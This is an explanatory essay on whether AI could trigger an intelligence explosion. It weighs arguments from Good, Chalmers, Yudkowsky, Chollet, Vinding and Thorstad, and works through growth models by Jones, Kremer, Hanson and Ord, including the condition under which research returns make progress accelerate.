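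Philippon supports this with a thought experiment about the boom of the 1930s. A model with a constant growth rate implies that output per hour today would be twice as high if the boom had happened twenty years earlier. A model in which growth comes in equal steps implies that GDP would be about 15% higher. Philippon finds the doubling implausible, and most people would probably agree. But the example concerns electrification, which helped researchers without replacing them. AI systems that did the research themselves would create a much more direct feedback loop.

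Steady growth also required research effort to double every 13 years, which people alone can't sustain for long. If research employed 1% of workers today and the workforce stayed the same size, doubling at that rate would raise the share to 64% after 78 years. Predicting another century of 2% growth therefore requires assuming that research will become easier, that it will need less growth in effort, or that something other than people will do much of the work.

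## Objections to the idea that intelligence can improve itself faster and faster

If AI systems did the research, the supply of researchers could keep growing after the supply of people ran out, but progress wouldn't necessarily accelerate. Some critics deny that a machine could keep raising its own intelligence. Others accept that it could, but deny that the gains would compound, with each one helping to produce the next. A third group accepts that the gains would compound, but denies that they would do so quickly. Growth data can help settle the disputes about compounding and its speed, but not the dispute about whether continued improvement is possible, which depends on what intelligence is.

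### The premise that gains are proportional

Chalmers divides Good's argument into three premises. The first is that people will build AI as intelligent as an average human. The second is that AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon afterwards. The third is that, soon after that, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He gives loose timescales of centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. He excludes cases where disasters or deliberate decisions stop development.

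The last step relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. According to this thesis, as quoted in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), a given increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Chalmers called this the key issue and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators on his article focused on it.

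Suppose people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves. If each generation then improves on the last by 10%, the fiftieth will be about 117 times as intelligent as humans. But if each gain is only nine-tenths as large as the one before (10%, 9%, 8.1% and so on), the machines will keep improving forever but never exceed about 2.65 times the human level.

Even the proportionality thesis doesn't guarantee acceleration. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last and takes two years, intelligence grows at a steady rate of about 5% a year. The growth rate rises only if the generations get shorter. In an example from Chalmers, each machine also runs twice as fast as its predecessor, so a generation that takes two years of the machine's own time takes two calendar years at first, then one, then six months, and infinitely many generations fit into four years. He expects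 the laws of physics to stop this process, but doubts that human brains are anywhere near the physical limit.

Yudkowsky argues that an AI can invest its thinking in getting faster chips, more machines or better algorithms, and that what matters is how much additional thinking it gets in return. He illustrates this with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Physicists use k for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction fades if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

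In Fermi's pile, each fission caused an average of 1.0006 more, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. The count grew that slowly because the reaction needed the 0.6% of neutrons that atoms release after a delay. If immediate neutrons alone had produced the same average, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. The growth rate therefore depends on how quickly the returns arrive as well as on their size.

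For AI, Yudkowsky describes a "fizzle" with k below 1, a "combustion" with k slightly above 1, in which AI gradually speeds up the whole economy, and an "explosion" with large and immediate returns. In the fizzle, returns might rise only with the logarithm (here in base 10) of the work invested. A million units of work would then yield 6 units, and adding those 6 to the million would raise the yield only to 6.000003.

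If each improvement leads to k further improvements, and both k and the length of each cycle stay constant, the growth rate also stays constant, even if it is high. Yudkowsky's explosion is therefore a jump to much faster growth, and growth keeps accelerating after that only if returns rise or cycles shorten as the AI improves. Yudkowsky offers the uranium chain reaction as an illustration, not as evidence that AI would behave the same way.

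### Intelligence as part of a larger system

The AI researcher François Chollet, who created the programming tool Keras, doubts that anyone can turn up intelligence by itself. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), in which Yudkowsky answers him point by point, quotes an essay with roughly this argument:

1. How well a mind solves problems depends on its body, senses, upbringing and culture as well as its brain.
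2. Improving one part of such a system helps only until the other parts hold it back, just as a faster conveyor belt won't speed up a whole factory.
3. An AI therefore can't become arbitrarily intelligent by redesigning its own "brain".

Chollet doubts that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days. He points out that children who grow up in the wild don't develop normal human intelligence, and that people with exceptional IQs don't take over the world. He also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems.

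The theorem is the weakest part of the case. "All possible problems" include worlds without patterns, where learning is useless. In a world with patterns, some methods are more general than others. MIRI compares ways of predicting coin flips. A program that always gives heads a 73% chance is ideal for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time. Laplace's rule, which Karnofsky applied to the history of AI, does nearly as well on that coin after a couple of hundred flips, and it can adapt to any other coin. A person can also notice that a sequence repeats heads, tails, tails, a pattern Laplace's rule cannot detect.

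The limits of human geniuses don't show much about how far other kinds of minds could go either, because all human brains have nearly the same size and design. The cleverest chimpanzee likewise doesn't show what humans can do. Starting from only the rules of Go, the program AlphaGo Zero played against itself for three days and became better than the best human players, which no person could have done alone.

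Go is a favourable example, though, because the rules supply everything a player needs to practise, whereas a chemist must wait for reactions to finish. Chollet is right that a mind needs experience of its environment, but he doesn't show how much. An AI that took three days to learn to control an octopus's body would be consistent with his first premise and still be far ahead of any human.

Good's argument also doesn't require general intelligence. Thorstad points out that Chalmers could replace "intelligence" throughout with another term, such as the ability to design AI systems. Much of the environment for designing AI systems consists of computers, which AI systems can use directly. Chollet later proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so he doesn't deny that we can compare systems.

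This objection comes closest of those here to denying that open-ended self-improvement is possible. It does not prove that such improvement is impossible, but it does show that an AI may need new experience from the outside world for each improvement.

### One mind against a whole economy

Chollet also argues that civilization as a whole builds AI, and that no individual, human or machine, could do it alone. The writer Magnus Vinding developed a similar idea into two models of growth.

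In one model, human thinking is the main limit on progress, so machines that outthink people would set off an intelligence explosion. In the other, progress has many limits, including mines, power stations and scientific instruments, and people have used their best tools to build better ones for centuries. Machines that outthink people would then mostly continue the existing trend. Vinding suspects that people miss this disagreement because "intelligence" can mean either the abilities of one mind or the ability to achieve goals in general. A civilization has far more of this general ability than any of its members.

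He finds the model with many limits more plausible. Human brains have hardly changed in 20,000 years, while tools have changed enormously. Computers have been far better than people at arithmetic since around 1950, but economic growth hasn't exploded. The world economy grew by more than 5% a year in the 1960s and by about 3% in the 2010s, although slower population growth explains part of the fall. Some technologies, such as electric motors, are already close to their physical limits, but others, such as heat pumps, are still far from them. When it is 10°C colder outside than inside, a perfect heat pump would deliver about 30 units of heat per unit of electricity, and current ones deliver about four.

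The history of brains supports Vinding's argument less than it seems to. The human population has grown more than a thousandfold in those 20,000 years, so the total amount of thinking grew along with the tools. Nobody could improve the brains themselves, so history doesn't show what would have happened if they had.

Computers were also superhuman at arithmetic for decades without causing an intelligence explosion, because people still did the other steps. If machines do nine-tenths of a job instantly and people do the rest at the old pace, the job gets at most ten times faster. Thorstad uses this calculation to show how a single slow step could hold back self-improving AI. The calculation also implies that automating the last tenth could speed up the job more than automating everything before it, unless something other than people is just as slow. Vinding expects hardware production to be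 that slow step.

Even if a slow step cancels most of a speed-up, what remains can still be large. MIRI guesses that AI might progress 50 times faster if AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster, even if they couldn't do new experiments in physics or biology. Giving today's researchers computers that are a thousand times faster might speed up progress fivefold at most. These numbers are guesses, but Vinding's argument works only if the first multiplier is near 1, and he gives no calculation to show that it is.

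Progress could accelerate even if no single system got ahead of everyone else, so the two questions are separate. On the second, the chess champion Garry Kasparov once beat thousands of opponents who coordinated their moves online under four strong players, which shows that a crowd doesn't always think better than one person. However, chess, unlike technology, requires no mines or factories. On the first, Yudkowsky describes a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which computers run copies of human minds and the whole economy doubles within months. Progress in this model comes from everyone's machines and tools together, as Vinding thinks it does, and still becomes far faster.

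Vinding accepts that improvements compound but denies that AI would make them compound much faster. Growth data so far support his view. However, they all come from economies in which people did part of the work at nearly every stage.

### Linear science from exponential effort

Chollet (2012), in *The Singularity is not coming*, makes an argument that doesn't depend on what intelligence is:

1. The resources for science have grown exponentially. The number of scientists doubled about every 50 years from 1500 to 1900, and rose roughly tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century.
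2. Each discovery also gives scientists better tools and a better understanding of their field.
3. Scientific progress has nevertheless been roughly linear. Physics advanced no further between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940.
4. Discoveries must therefore be getting exponentially harder, and a self-improving AI would stagnate unless someone gave it exponentially growing resources.

Chollet's claim that progress is linear rests mostly on impression, and the measurements conflict. MIRI agrees that recent science has progressed linearly, which it blames on bureaucracy, but objects that world GDP has grown exponentially. Philippon's finding that productivity grows linearly supports Chollet's view, but the doubling of transistor counts doesn't.

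Chollet uses a simulation to support the idea that difficulty rises exponentially. A new field contains 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and a random amount of effort required, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one after another, each with 100 points of effort, and pick the discoveries that give the greatest total impact within that limit. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher achieves an impact of 801, the second 310 and the third 246.

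He calls this an exponential decline, but an exponential decline from 801 to 310 would continue to about 120, not 246. The running totals are 801, 1,111 and 1,357, so total impact grows roughly with the square root of the number of researchers. If the number of researchers grew exponentially, total impact would too, at half the rate, until the field began to run out of good discoveries. The simulation therefore doesn't explain why progress should be linear.

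In Chollet's model of a self-improving AI, each discovery makes the AI faster, but each is smaller than the last by a constant factor. The AI's total knowledge approaches a ceiling, so its speed levels off and its rate of progress approaches zero. He grants that a large stock of big discoveries could allow exponential progress at first. Under the square-root pattern, doubling what the AI knows takes four times the total effort. If its working speed rises in proportion to its knowledge, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so progress is linear and does not accelerate.

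Past science is a poor test of whether intelligence can improve itself faster and faster, because research mostly didn't produce more researchers. The number of researchers rose because populations grew, more people went to university, and governments and firms hired more scientists. Yudkowsky notes that people have never been able to use the gains from agriculture, science or computers to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons.

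Suppose each advance takes twice as much work as the one before, and the first takes a year. A team of fixed size then needs two years for the second and four for the third. If each advance instead lets developers run three times as many AI researchers, the second takes eight months, the third takes about five, and the whole series takes less than three years, however many advances it has. But if each advance supports only one and a half times as many, the second takes 16 months, and progress slows even though every advance still adds researchers. The problems get harder at the same rate in all three cases. Chollet's history of science is evidence about that rate, but it contains little evidence about how many researchers an advance could add.

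Research did produce some of its own inputs. Better farming and medicine helped populations grow, and research produced the computers that scientists now use. Chollet estimates that computers became a million times faster between 1960 and 2012, while knowledge of computer science grew only a few times broader. This is the best evidence for his view because research itself produced the faster computers. But people still had to think of the new algorithms, and they weren't thinking a million times faster.

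Chollet denies that gains compound into faster progress. Growth data can settle whether he is right, if they come from research whose results add to the research workforce.

### Harder improvements and the burden of proof

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may come close to human intelligence. He objects that an intelligence explosion requires intelligence to keep growing very fast until it has risen by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). He thinks the claim that this will happen starts with a low probability and that its defenders haven't produced the evidence to raise it. Fast growth often ends. For example, a well-known model from 1960 implied that the human population would become infinite by 2026 if its growth continued, but the United Nations has since projected that it will level off at around 11 billion.

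One objection is that research gets harder over time because the easiest discoveries are made first. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. AI researchers might be better at making discoveries, but the remaining ones would still be harder to make.

Thorstad then examines the evidence for Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which consists of one example. The computing pioneer Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, but his work led to the computer, while the average person's work led to nothing important. Thorstad replies that Turing worked at the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer. Both points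 are sound and leave the thesis with little support.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom offers a more detailed argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, based on the equation

rate of intelligence growth = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the quality-weighted effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the effort each unit of improvement takes. If optimization power is proportional to intelligence I and recalcitrance is constant, intelligence improves at a rate proportional to I, and growth is exponential. Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, which makes the rate proportional to I² and growth hyperbolic.

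Bostrom justifies falling recalcitrance, meaning that intelligence becomes easier to improve, by supposing that computing capacity has doubled about every 18 months under roughly constant effort. But the research effort behind Moore's law rose eighteen-fold, so Thorstad concludes that improvements became harder. This removes Bostrom's reason for expecting hyperbolic growth, though growth could still accelerate if effort rose faster than difficulty. Thorstad acknowledges in a footnote that diminishing returns concern what a fixed amount of research achieves, not how much research AI systems could supply. Some defenders of an intelligence explosion already include diminishing returns in their models.

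Yudkowsky cites evolution as evidence that intelligence is not so hard to improve. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans didn't take ten times as long as the step from earlier apes to *Homo erectus*, so brains apparently didn't become exponentially harder to improve. He calls this version of the argument incredibly oversimplified. Improvements that were easy for natural selection might also turn out to be hard for engineers.

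Thorstad adds that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in tasks such as chess, Go and weather forecasting. Few people would say that computers have become millions of times more intelligent, although their chips have millions of times as many transistors. However, chess and Go ratings are a poor way to judge whether gains are linear, because the answer depends on the scale. On the usual rating scale, every 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. The same problem affects claims that intelligence itself is growing exponentially, which is a reason to measure the speed of AI research instead.

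Thorstad's case is stronger against growth that continues through many factors of ten than against a large speed-up that ends, because even slowly rising difficulty adds up over many rounds of improvement. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. If that took five years, progress would have to be 20 times as fast as usual during that time, but it could then slow down.

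Thorstad concedes that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge, and he says weaker claims about AI and economic growth deserve serious consideration. He doesn't say how far research could get before the rising difficulty outweighed the additional effort. He objects that gains wouldn't compound fast enough for long enough, and testing this requires measuring how quickly both difficulty and effort rise.

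## How growth models derive steady, fading and accelerating progress

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published an equation that links the speed of progress to the number of researchers and the difficulty of finding new ideas. In this equation, progress fades if the number of researchers is fixed and settles at a steady rate if that number grows at a constant rate. Progress can accelerate if better technology itself leads to more researchers.

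### Jones's equation

Economists call the equation an idea production function:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is the amount it rises per year, and L is the number of researchers. The constant δ sets how much each researcher achieves.

The exponent λ measures how much additional researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling progress takes four times as many researchers. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Ord (2026) describes the two effects by their usual nicknames, saying that researchers "step on toes" when they duplicate each other's work and "fish out" a field when they find the easy ideas first.

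Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate = δ × L^λ / A^β

The growth rate rises with the number of researchers and falls as research gets harder. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate falls by 29% every time technology doubles.

A workforce of fixed size therefore produces fading progress. Technology keeps improving, but its growth rate falls towards zero. If β is 1, technology rises by equal steps.

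### Steady growth from a growing workforce

Now suppose the number of researchers grows at a rate n. The top of the fraction then grows at λn a year, and the bottom grows at β times the growth rate of technology. The two balance when

growth rate of technology = λn / β

If technology grows faster than this rate, difficulty rises faster than effort and growth slows. If technology grows more slowly, effort rises faster than difficulty and growth speeds up. Growth settles at the same rate in both cases.

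Growth can stay steady for a century while ideas keep getting harder to find, as long as research effort keeps growing. The United States has had to double its research effort every 13 years, or increase it by about 5.3% a year, to keep income growing by 2% a year. In the equation, that makes λ/β about 0.4. The 2% rate isn't inherent to technology. If research effort had grown half as fast, income would eventually have grown by 1% a year.

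The equation also implies that growth would halve after 1/(λn) years if the research workforce stopped growing. That is 19 years if λ is 1 and 47 years if λ is 0.4.

The century of steady growth is only weak evidence that Jones was right, because any pair of constant growth rates fits his equation for some value of λ/β. A better test is whether the equation also fits periods when growth was not steady.

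### When technology fed more people

For most of history, better technology meant more food, and more food meant more people. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built a model of the world economy on this link. It has three steps:

1. Every person has the same small chance of inventing something, so twice as many people produce twice as many inventions.
2. Everyone can use an invention, however many people there are, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to the population.
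3. Population rises until income per head is back at the level where births and deaths balance, so better technology leads to more people instead of richer ones.

The growth rate of the population should therefore be proportional to its size, which is hyperbolic growth. Kremer compared this prediction with estimates of world population going back a million years, some of which appear below. Each growth rate is the average until the next date in his series, and the doubling times follow from the rates.

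| Year | Population | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 125,000 | 0.0003% | 233,000 years |
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.0045% | 15,000 years |
| 4000 BC | 7 million | 0.069% | 1,000 years |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.056% | 1,240 years |
| 1650 | 545 million | 0.23% | 310 years |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.83% | 83 years |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% | 34 years |

From the first row to the last, the population grew about 24,000-fold and its growth rate rose about 6,800-fold, so growth accelerated in the strict sense.

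Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with each other. Those with more land, and so more people at the start, developed technology faster. Ideas cross borders today, so the model doesn't predict that large countries will outpace small ones. Belgium, for example, is rich although it has invented only a small part of the technology it uses.

An alternative explanation is that existing technology speeds up further progress regardless of the number of people, much as Kurzweil supposed. Kremer calculated that for this effect to match the long historical record, doubling the level of technology would have to multiply its growth rate by eight. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not increase eightfold. The number of people therefore seems to have been essential to the acceleration.

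### How good the long record is

Kremer's estimates for dates before 200 BC are rough because they rely on archaeology and anthropology rather than censuses. Random errors would tend to hide the pattern rather than create it, and he found a similar relationship when he used only the years since 200 BC. But the pattern is weak in the middle of the record. By his figures, the population in AD 1 was 24 times as large as in 4000 BC but was growing slightly more slowly.

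Estimates of total output are even less reliable. Hanson (2000) explains that the economist Brad De Long filled a gap of many centuries by applying a relationship between population growth and income from about 1850 to 1950. Where population grew faster, he inferred that people had been richer. The output figures for those centuries are partly derived from population figures, so they are not independent evidence that the economy accelerated.

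More than one growth curve fits such data. In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (Hanson, 1998), the economist Robin Hanson divides two million years of output into three periods of steady exponential growth: hunting, farming and industry. Output grew a few hundredfold in each period, and each grew about a hundred times as fast as the one before. He takes this as a weak sign that a new mode could appear within a century, with the economy doubling in days. But in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), a message about an earlier version of this work, he gave a doubling time of one month to four years. Such a large change in the forecast is not surprising, because he had only two past transitions to extrapolate from.

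In an essay for Open Philanthropy, David Roodman instead fitted a single accelerating process with random shocks to the history of world output. On this view, periods of slow growth are setbacks in a long acceleration. He points out that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment, but admits that nobody can be sure the present one will end the same way.

If growth accelerated continuously, the past century of steady growth is a departure from the trend that needs explaining, whereas if growth came in separate modes, a steady century is normal and the question is what might start the next one. Cold Takes' *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* treats both readings as open. Its only firm claim is that growth since the Industrial Revolution has been far faster than in any earlier phase and has lasted a far shorter time.

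Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, criticizes attempts to forecast an explosion from this history. He argues that the early data are too poor to establish a smooth acceleration, and that the mechanism behind Kremer's model no longer works because higher incomes have stopped leading to more births. The second point matters more, because even a perfect record of past acceleration would be weak evidence about the future if its cause has gone.

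Kremer's own model includes this change. As technology accelerates, population eventually can't keep up, so income per head rises, and beyond some level of income people have fewer children. Population growth peaked in the 1960s and then declined. The 1960 model that implied an infinite population by 2026 left out this change, and Kremer suspects the forecast was a joke.

Once technology no longer increases the population, Jones's equation gives steady growth again as long as the number of researchers grows steadily for other reasons. Kremer used this to estimate the exponents. He assumed that population grows 1% a year and technology 2%, which makes λ/β equal to 2. Using the growth of research effort instead gives about 0.4, because research effort has grown much faster than the population. Any estimate of λ/β therefore depends on what counts as an input to research.

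Both periods fit one rule. Suppose each 1% improvement in technology raises the amount of research labour by s%. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λs − β), and progress accelerates if

s × λ/β > 1

When technology has no effect on the number of researchers, s is 0 and progress can't accelerate, although it can stay steady if the number grows for other reasons. In Kremer's farming economy, where land accounts for about a third of output, doubling technology would feed eight times as many people, so s is 3 and growth accelerates if λ/β is above one third.

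### When AI research produces AI researchers

If AI systems did all the research, better software would increase the amount of research labour directly. Let C be the computing power that runs these systems and A their efficiency, meaning how much research they do per unit of computing power. The effective number of researchers is then

L = C × A

Doubling efficiency doubles the workforce without a single new chip, so s is 1. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

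dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

and, after dividing by A,

growth rate = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the returns to research effort, r = λ/β. With computing power fixed, software progress fades if r is below 1, continues at a constant growth rate if r is exactly 1, and accelerates if r is above 1, with the growth rate rising as the software improves.

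From here on, r means λ/β. Ord uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which is easy to confuse with λ/β because both have a threshold of 1. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, λ/β is 1.5 but Ord's exponent is 1.2.

Two examples show how much the difference between these cases matters. Both assume that computing power is fixed, that AI does all the research, and that software efficiency initially grows at a continuously compounded rate of 1.1 a year, enough to triple it in a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of about this rate for one part of AI training.

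Each year, 1 divided by the growth rate falls by λ − β, or rises by β − λ if β is larger.

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the reciprocal of the growth rate falls by 0.2 a year. It starts at 1/1.1, or 0.909, and reaches 1/11, or 0.091, when growth is ten times as fast. That drop of 0.818 takes about 4.1 years, by which time the software is 100,000 times as efficient as at the start.

With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, the reciprocal of the growth rate rises by 0.1 a year. The growth rate halves from 1.1 to 0.55 when its reciprocal reaches 1.818, which takes about 9.1 years. The software still becomes about 1,000 times as efficient in that time. The table also includes a case with r = 1 for comparison.

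| Years | Efficiency if r = 0.8 | Efficiency if r = 1 | Efficiency if r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 7.3 | 9.0 | 18 |
| 3 | 17 | 27 | 220 |
| 4 | 38 | 81 | 40,000 |

The three paths would be hard to tell apart in real data after one year, but after four years the fastest is about a thousand times as high as the slowest. Fading progress can also be very fast by ordinary standards, so a 38-fold improvement in software over four years would not prove that an explosion is happening.

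The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates, and how quickly it does so depends on λ − β and the initial growth rate. If λ and β were both twice as large in the first example, at 1.2 and 0.8, r would still be 1.5, but growth would become ten times as fast in two years instead of four.

Chan and colleagues expect r to fall below 1 eventually, because computing has physical limits, but they don't know how much progress is possible before then. Cunningham and colleagues describe how an acceleration could end much sooner. If two processes each take half of the computing power used for training, and AI research improves only one of them, efficiency can at most double. They call the result a "growth spurt".

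### More researchers or better ones

If better software only makes the same AI systems cheaper to run, greater efficiency translates directly into a larger workforce. But some research makes AI systems more capable instead. To use the same equation for this case, Chan and colleagues must assume that gains in capability are worth a proportional number of additional researchers, which they call potentially questionable. Ord says that models of this kind describe a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He considers them something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent.

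In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to the assumption that enough weak researchers can substitute for a strong one. On that assumption, a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli's alternative divides research into tasks, some of which only people can do. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much it gets done on them per unit of computing power. Improving efficiency alone eventually stops helping because the human tasks hold everything up. Improving capability alone spreads the same computing power over more and more tasks. Acceleration therefore requires two ratios to be above 1:

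efficiency returns = λη / β

capability returns = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

A 1% improvement in technology raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the human-only share of tasks by μ%. If η is 1, the first ratio equals r. The parameter σ measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less work on another. It is 0 if such substitution is impossible and rises towards 1 as substitution gets easier.

The maximum speed of a job depends heavily on σ. Thorstad uses a calculation in which a job can go no faster than its human steps allow. There σ is 0, and halving the human share at most doubles the speed. Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61, at which halving the human share raises the maximum speed about sixfold.

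In this model, progress can accelerate without limit even though AI never takes over the last human task, so an intelligence explosion doesn't require full automation. But the condition for one is stricter than r > 1, because fast progress on efficiency can't compensate for slow progress on capability.

### Explosive growth without an infinite endpoint

When r is constant and above 1, the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. In the example with r = 1.5, that happens after about 4.5 years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes capabilities will become infinite, and says the models are useful only if they fit a substantial part of the curve before something stops the growth.

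He also shows that growth can accelerate without ever reaching infinity. The infinite endpoint comes from assuming that the speed of progress is proportional to a fixed power of A. If the speed is instead proportional to A × log(A), A grows faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date. This could happen if each AI researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of the total number of researchers, for example because they learned a little from each other. Ord's simpler example is a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. Its growth is accelerating, but if the pattern continues, the measure always stays finite.

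Ord's other correction is to Jones's treatment of improvement as continuous, as if every advance immediately began to speed up research. Real AI systems improve in rounds, in which developers find an improvement, build it into a new system and put that system to work. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time.

If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any date. Each adds a finite amount, so the total gain by that date is finite, however large the individual gains become. The total can become infinite by a finite date only if the rounds shorten towards zero fast enough for infinitely many to fit. In Chalmers's example they do, because rounds of two years, one year, six months and so on add up to four years. Rounds of a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on also shorten towards zero, but too slowly. The first 83 take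 five years, the first ten years contain more than 12,000, and the total time has no limit.

Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum time that each round of AI improvement can take. A better program for organizing an AI system's work might take seconds to write, but better methods of initial training take months, and a successor to today's chipmaking machines could take decades. Suppose each round improves AI by 30%. With rounds of four months, AI improves 2.2-fold a year. If automation shortens the rounds to one month and no further, it improves 23-fold a year. Growth accelerates while the rounds shorten, then becomes steady at a much higher rate, and eventually slows as AI approaches some limit.

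This path avoids the infinite endpoint that critics reject, but progress can still be fast. Ord warns that even a constant speed-up could be dangerous. If research ran ten times as fast, a decade's worth of advances would arrive every year.

His analysis also implies that measurements can't settle whether growth will ever reach infinity, because that depends on the whole curve, including parts that nobody has observed. A measured r above 1 is evidence that progress is accelerating over the range measured, but only limited evidence about how it will continue. Some measures can mislead even if they do go to infinity. An AI system with an infinite time horizon, for instance, would never fail at the kinds of task in the test, but it could still lack abilities that the test doesn't cover.

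### When output buys more researchers

The discussion so far has assumed that computing power is fixed, but AI companies spend their revenue on more chips. Better AI can therefore increase the research workforce by raising revenue as well as by running more efficiently. If AI and robots could do nearly all work, the whole economy could expand its workforce in the same way, by spending income on more chips and robots.

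Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Coefficient Giving, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, finds that standard growth models typically predict explosive growth if machines can replace workers very effectively. In an ordinary economy, adding machines leads to a shortage of people to operate them. If the machines need no operators, more machines produce more output, which pays for more machines. Erdil and Besiroglu, who gave roughly even odds to explosive growth this century, rely on the same mechanism.

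A small model shows how this changes the threshold. Let output be

Y = A × K^a

where K is the stock of machines, including robots and the computers that run AI, and a is a number that measures how much output rises when only the machines increase. If a is 0.9, then 10% more machines yield about 9% more output. Suppose that constant shares of output go into new machines and into research. In the long run, machines grow in line with output, which makes output proportional to A^(1/(1 − a)). With a at 0.9, each 1% improvement in technology eventually brings 10% more output and 10% more research.

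The rule from Kremer's economy applies again, with s now equal to 10, so growth accelerates if r is above 0.1. With fixed computing power, r had to be above 1. In general, the threshold is 1 − a. The economy-wide r of about 0.4, which reflects how much harder ideas have become to find, would be enough for any a above about 0.6. The growing difficulty of finding ideas therefore doesn't by itself rule out explosive growth once machines can do the work.

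The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues in *The Limits to Explosive Growth* that such results follow trivially from a "knife-edge" assumption. If a is slightly below 1, it says, each additional machine adds less than the last and growth stays finite, whereas if a is above 1, output grows to infinity. This is correct if technology stays the same, but when output also funds research, the threshold changes gradually with a, and a value of 0.9 isn't fundamentally different from 1.

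A better form of the objection is that a might not stay near 1. Land, energy and minerals are a small part of the economy's costs today, but they could become the main constraint if output grew a thousandfold. If nothing could replace them, a would fall as the economy grew, and the threshold would rise. The small model can't show when that would happen.

To determine whether growth accelerates, Cunningham and colleagues add up the strengths of the separate loops. A loop's strength is the product of the percentage effects along it. Suppose the loop through software has a strength of 0.7 and the loop through chip purchases has a strength of 0.4. With either loop alone, growth would fade, but together their strengths total 1.1, which is enough for growth to accelerate.

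The feedback loops that run through the economy are slower, because chip factories and power stations take years to build, whereas a company can start using new software almost immediately. Including these loops raises the chance that progress will eventually accelerate, but not the chance that it will do so in the next year or two.

Faster progress in software also may not speed up the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the "narrow" abilities that AI research requires from the "broad" ones that most other work requires. AI systems could keep getting better at optimizing algorithms while improving much more slowly at jobs whose results are hard to check. Someone can therefore expect AI research to accelerate and still agree with economists who forecast modest growth.

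### Why steady growth can't last either

Karnofsky argues that steady growth cannot continue indefinitely, although people often treat it as the safe forecast and acceleration as the extraordinary one. If the economy grew 2% a year for 8,200 years, it would become about 10^70 times its present size. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support more than one economy as large as today's. Growth must slow long before then, or end in some other way.

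This shows that steady growth is temporary, but it is a weak argument about any particular century. Someone can accept it and still expect 2% growth until 2100, with a slowdown at some point in the next few thousand years.

Jones's equation implies that growth will fade within decades rather than millennia if people remain the only researchers and their number levels off.

### Which doubts the models resolve

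In these models, a century of steady progress doesn't rule out later acceleration. According to Jones's equation, progress was steady because research effort grew steadily and technology did little to increase the number of potential researchers. AI would change the second condition, so the steady record alone can't show what would follow.

In these models, progress doesn't have to fade just because ideas get harder to find. Ideas get harder to find in every case here, including the ones where growth accelerates. Whether progress fades depends on whether research labour grows fast enough to compensate. With r at 0.8, Good's machines would keep designing better machines, but progress would still slow down.

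Other doubts concern numbers that the models take as inputs. Someone who thinks that a thousand average researchers can't replace a brilliant one doubts that λ is high, or that capability will improve fast enough. Chollet's view that a mind needs new experience from the outside world concerns how short a round of improvement can get. The belief that AI research will soon hit a wall concerns when r falls below 1. Expressing these doubts in the models' terms makes it easier to see what evidence would bear on them, but that evidence has to come from outside the models.

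## Whether AI research meets the condition for acceleration

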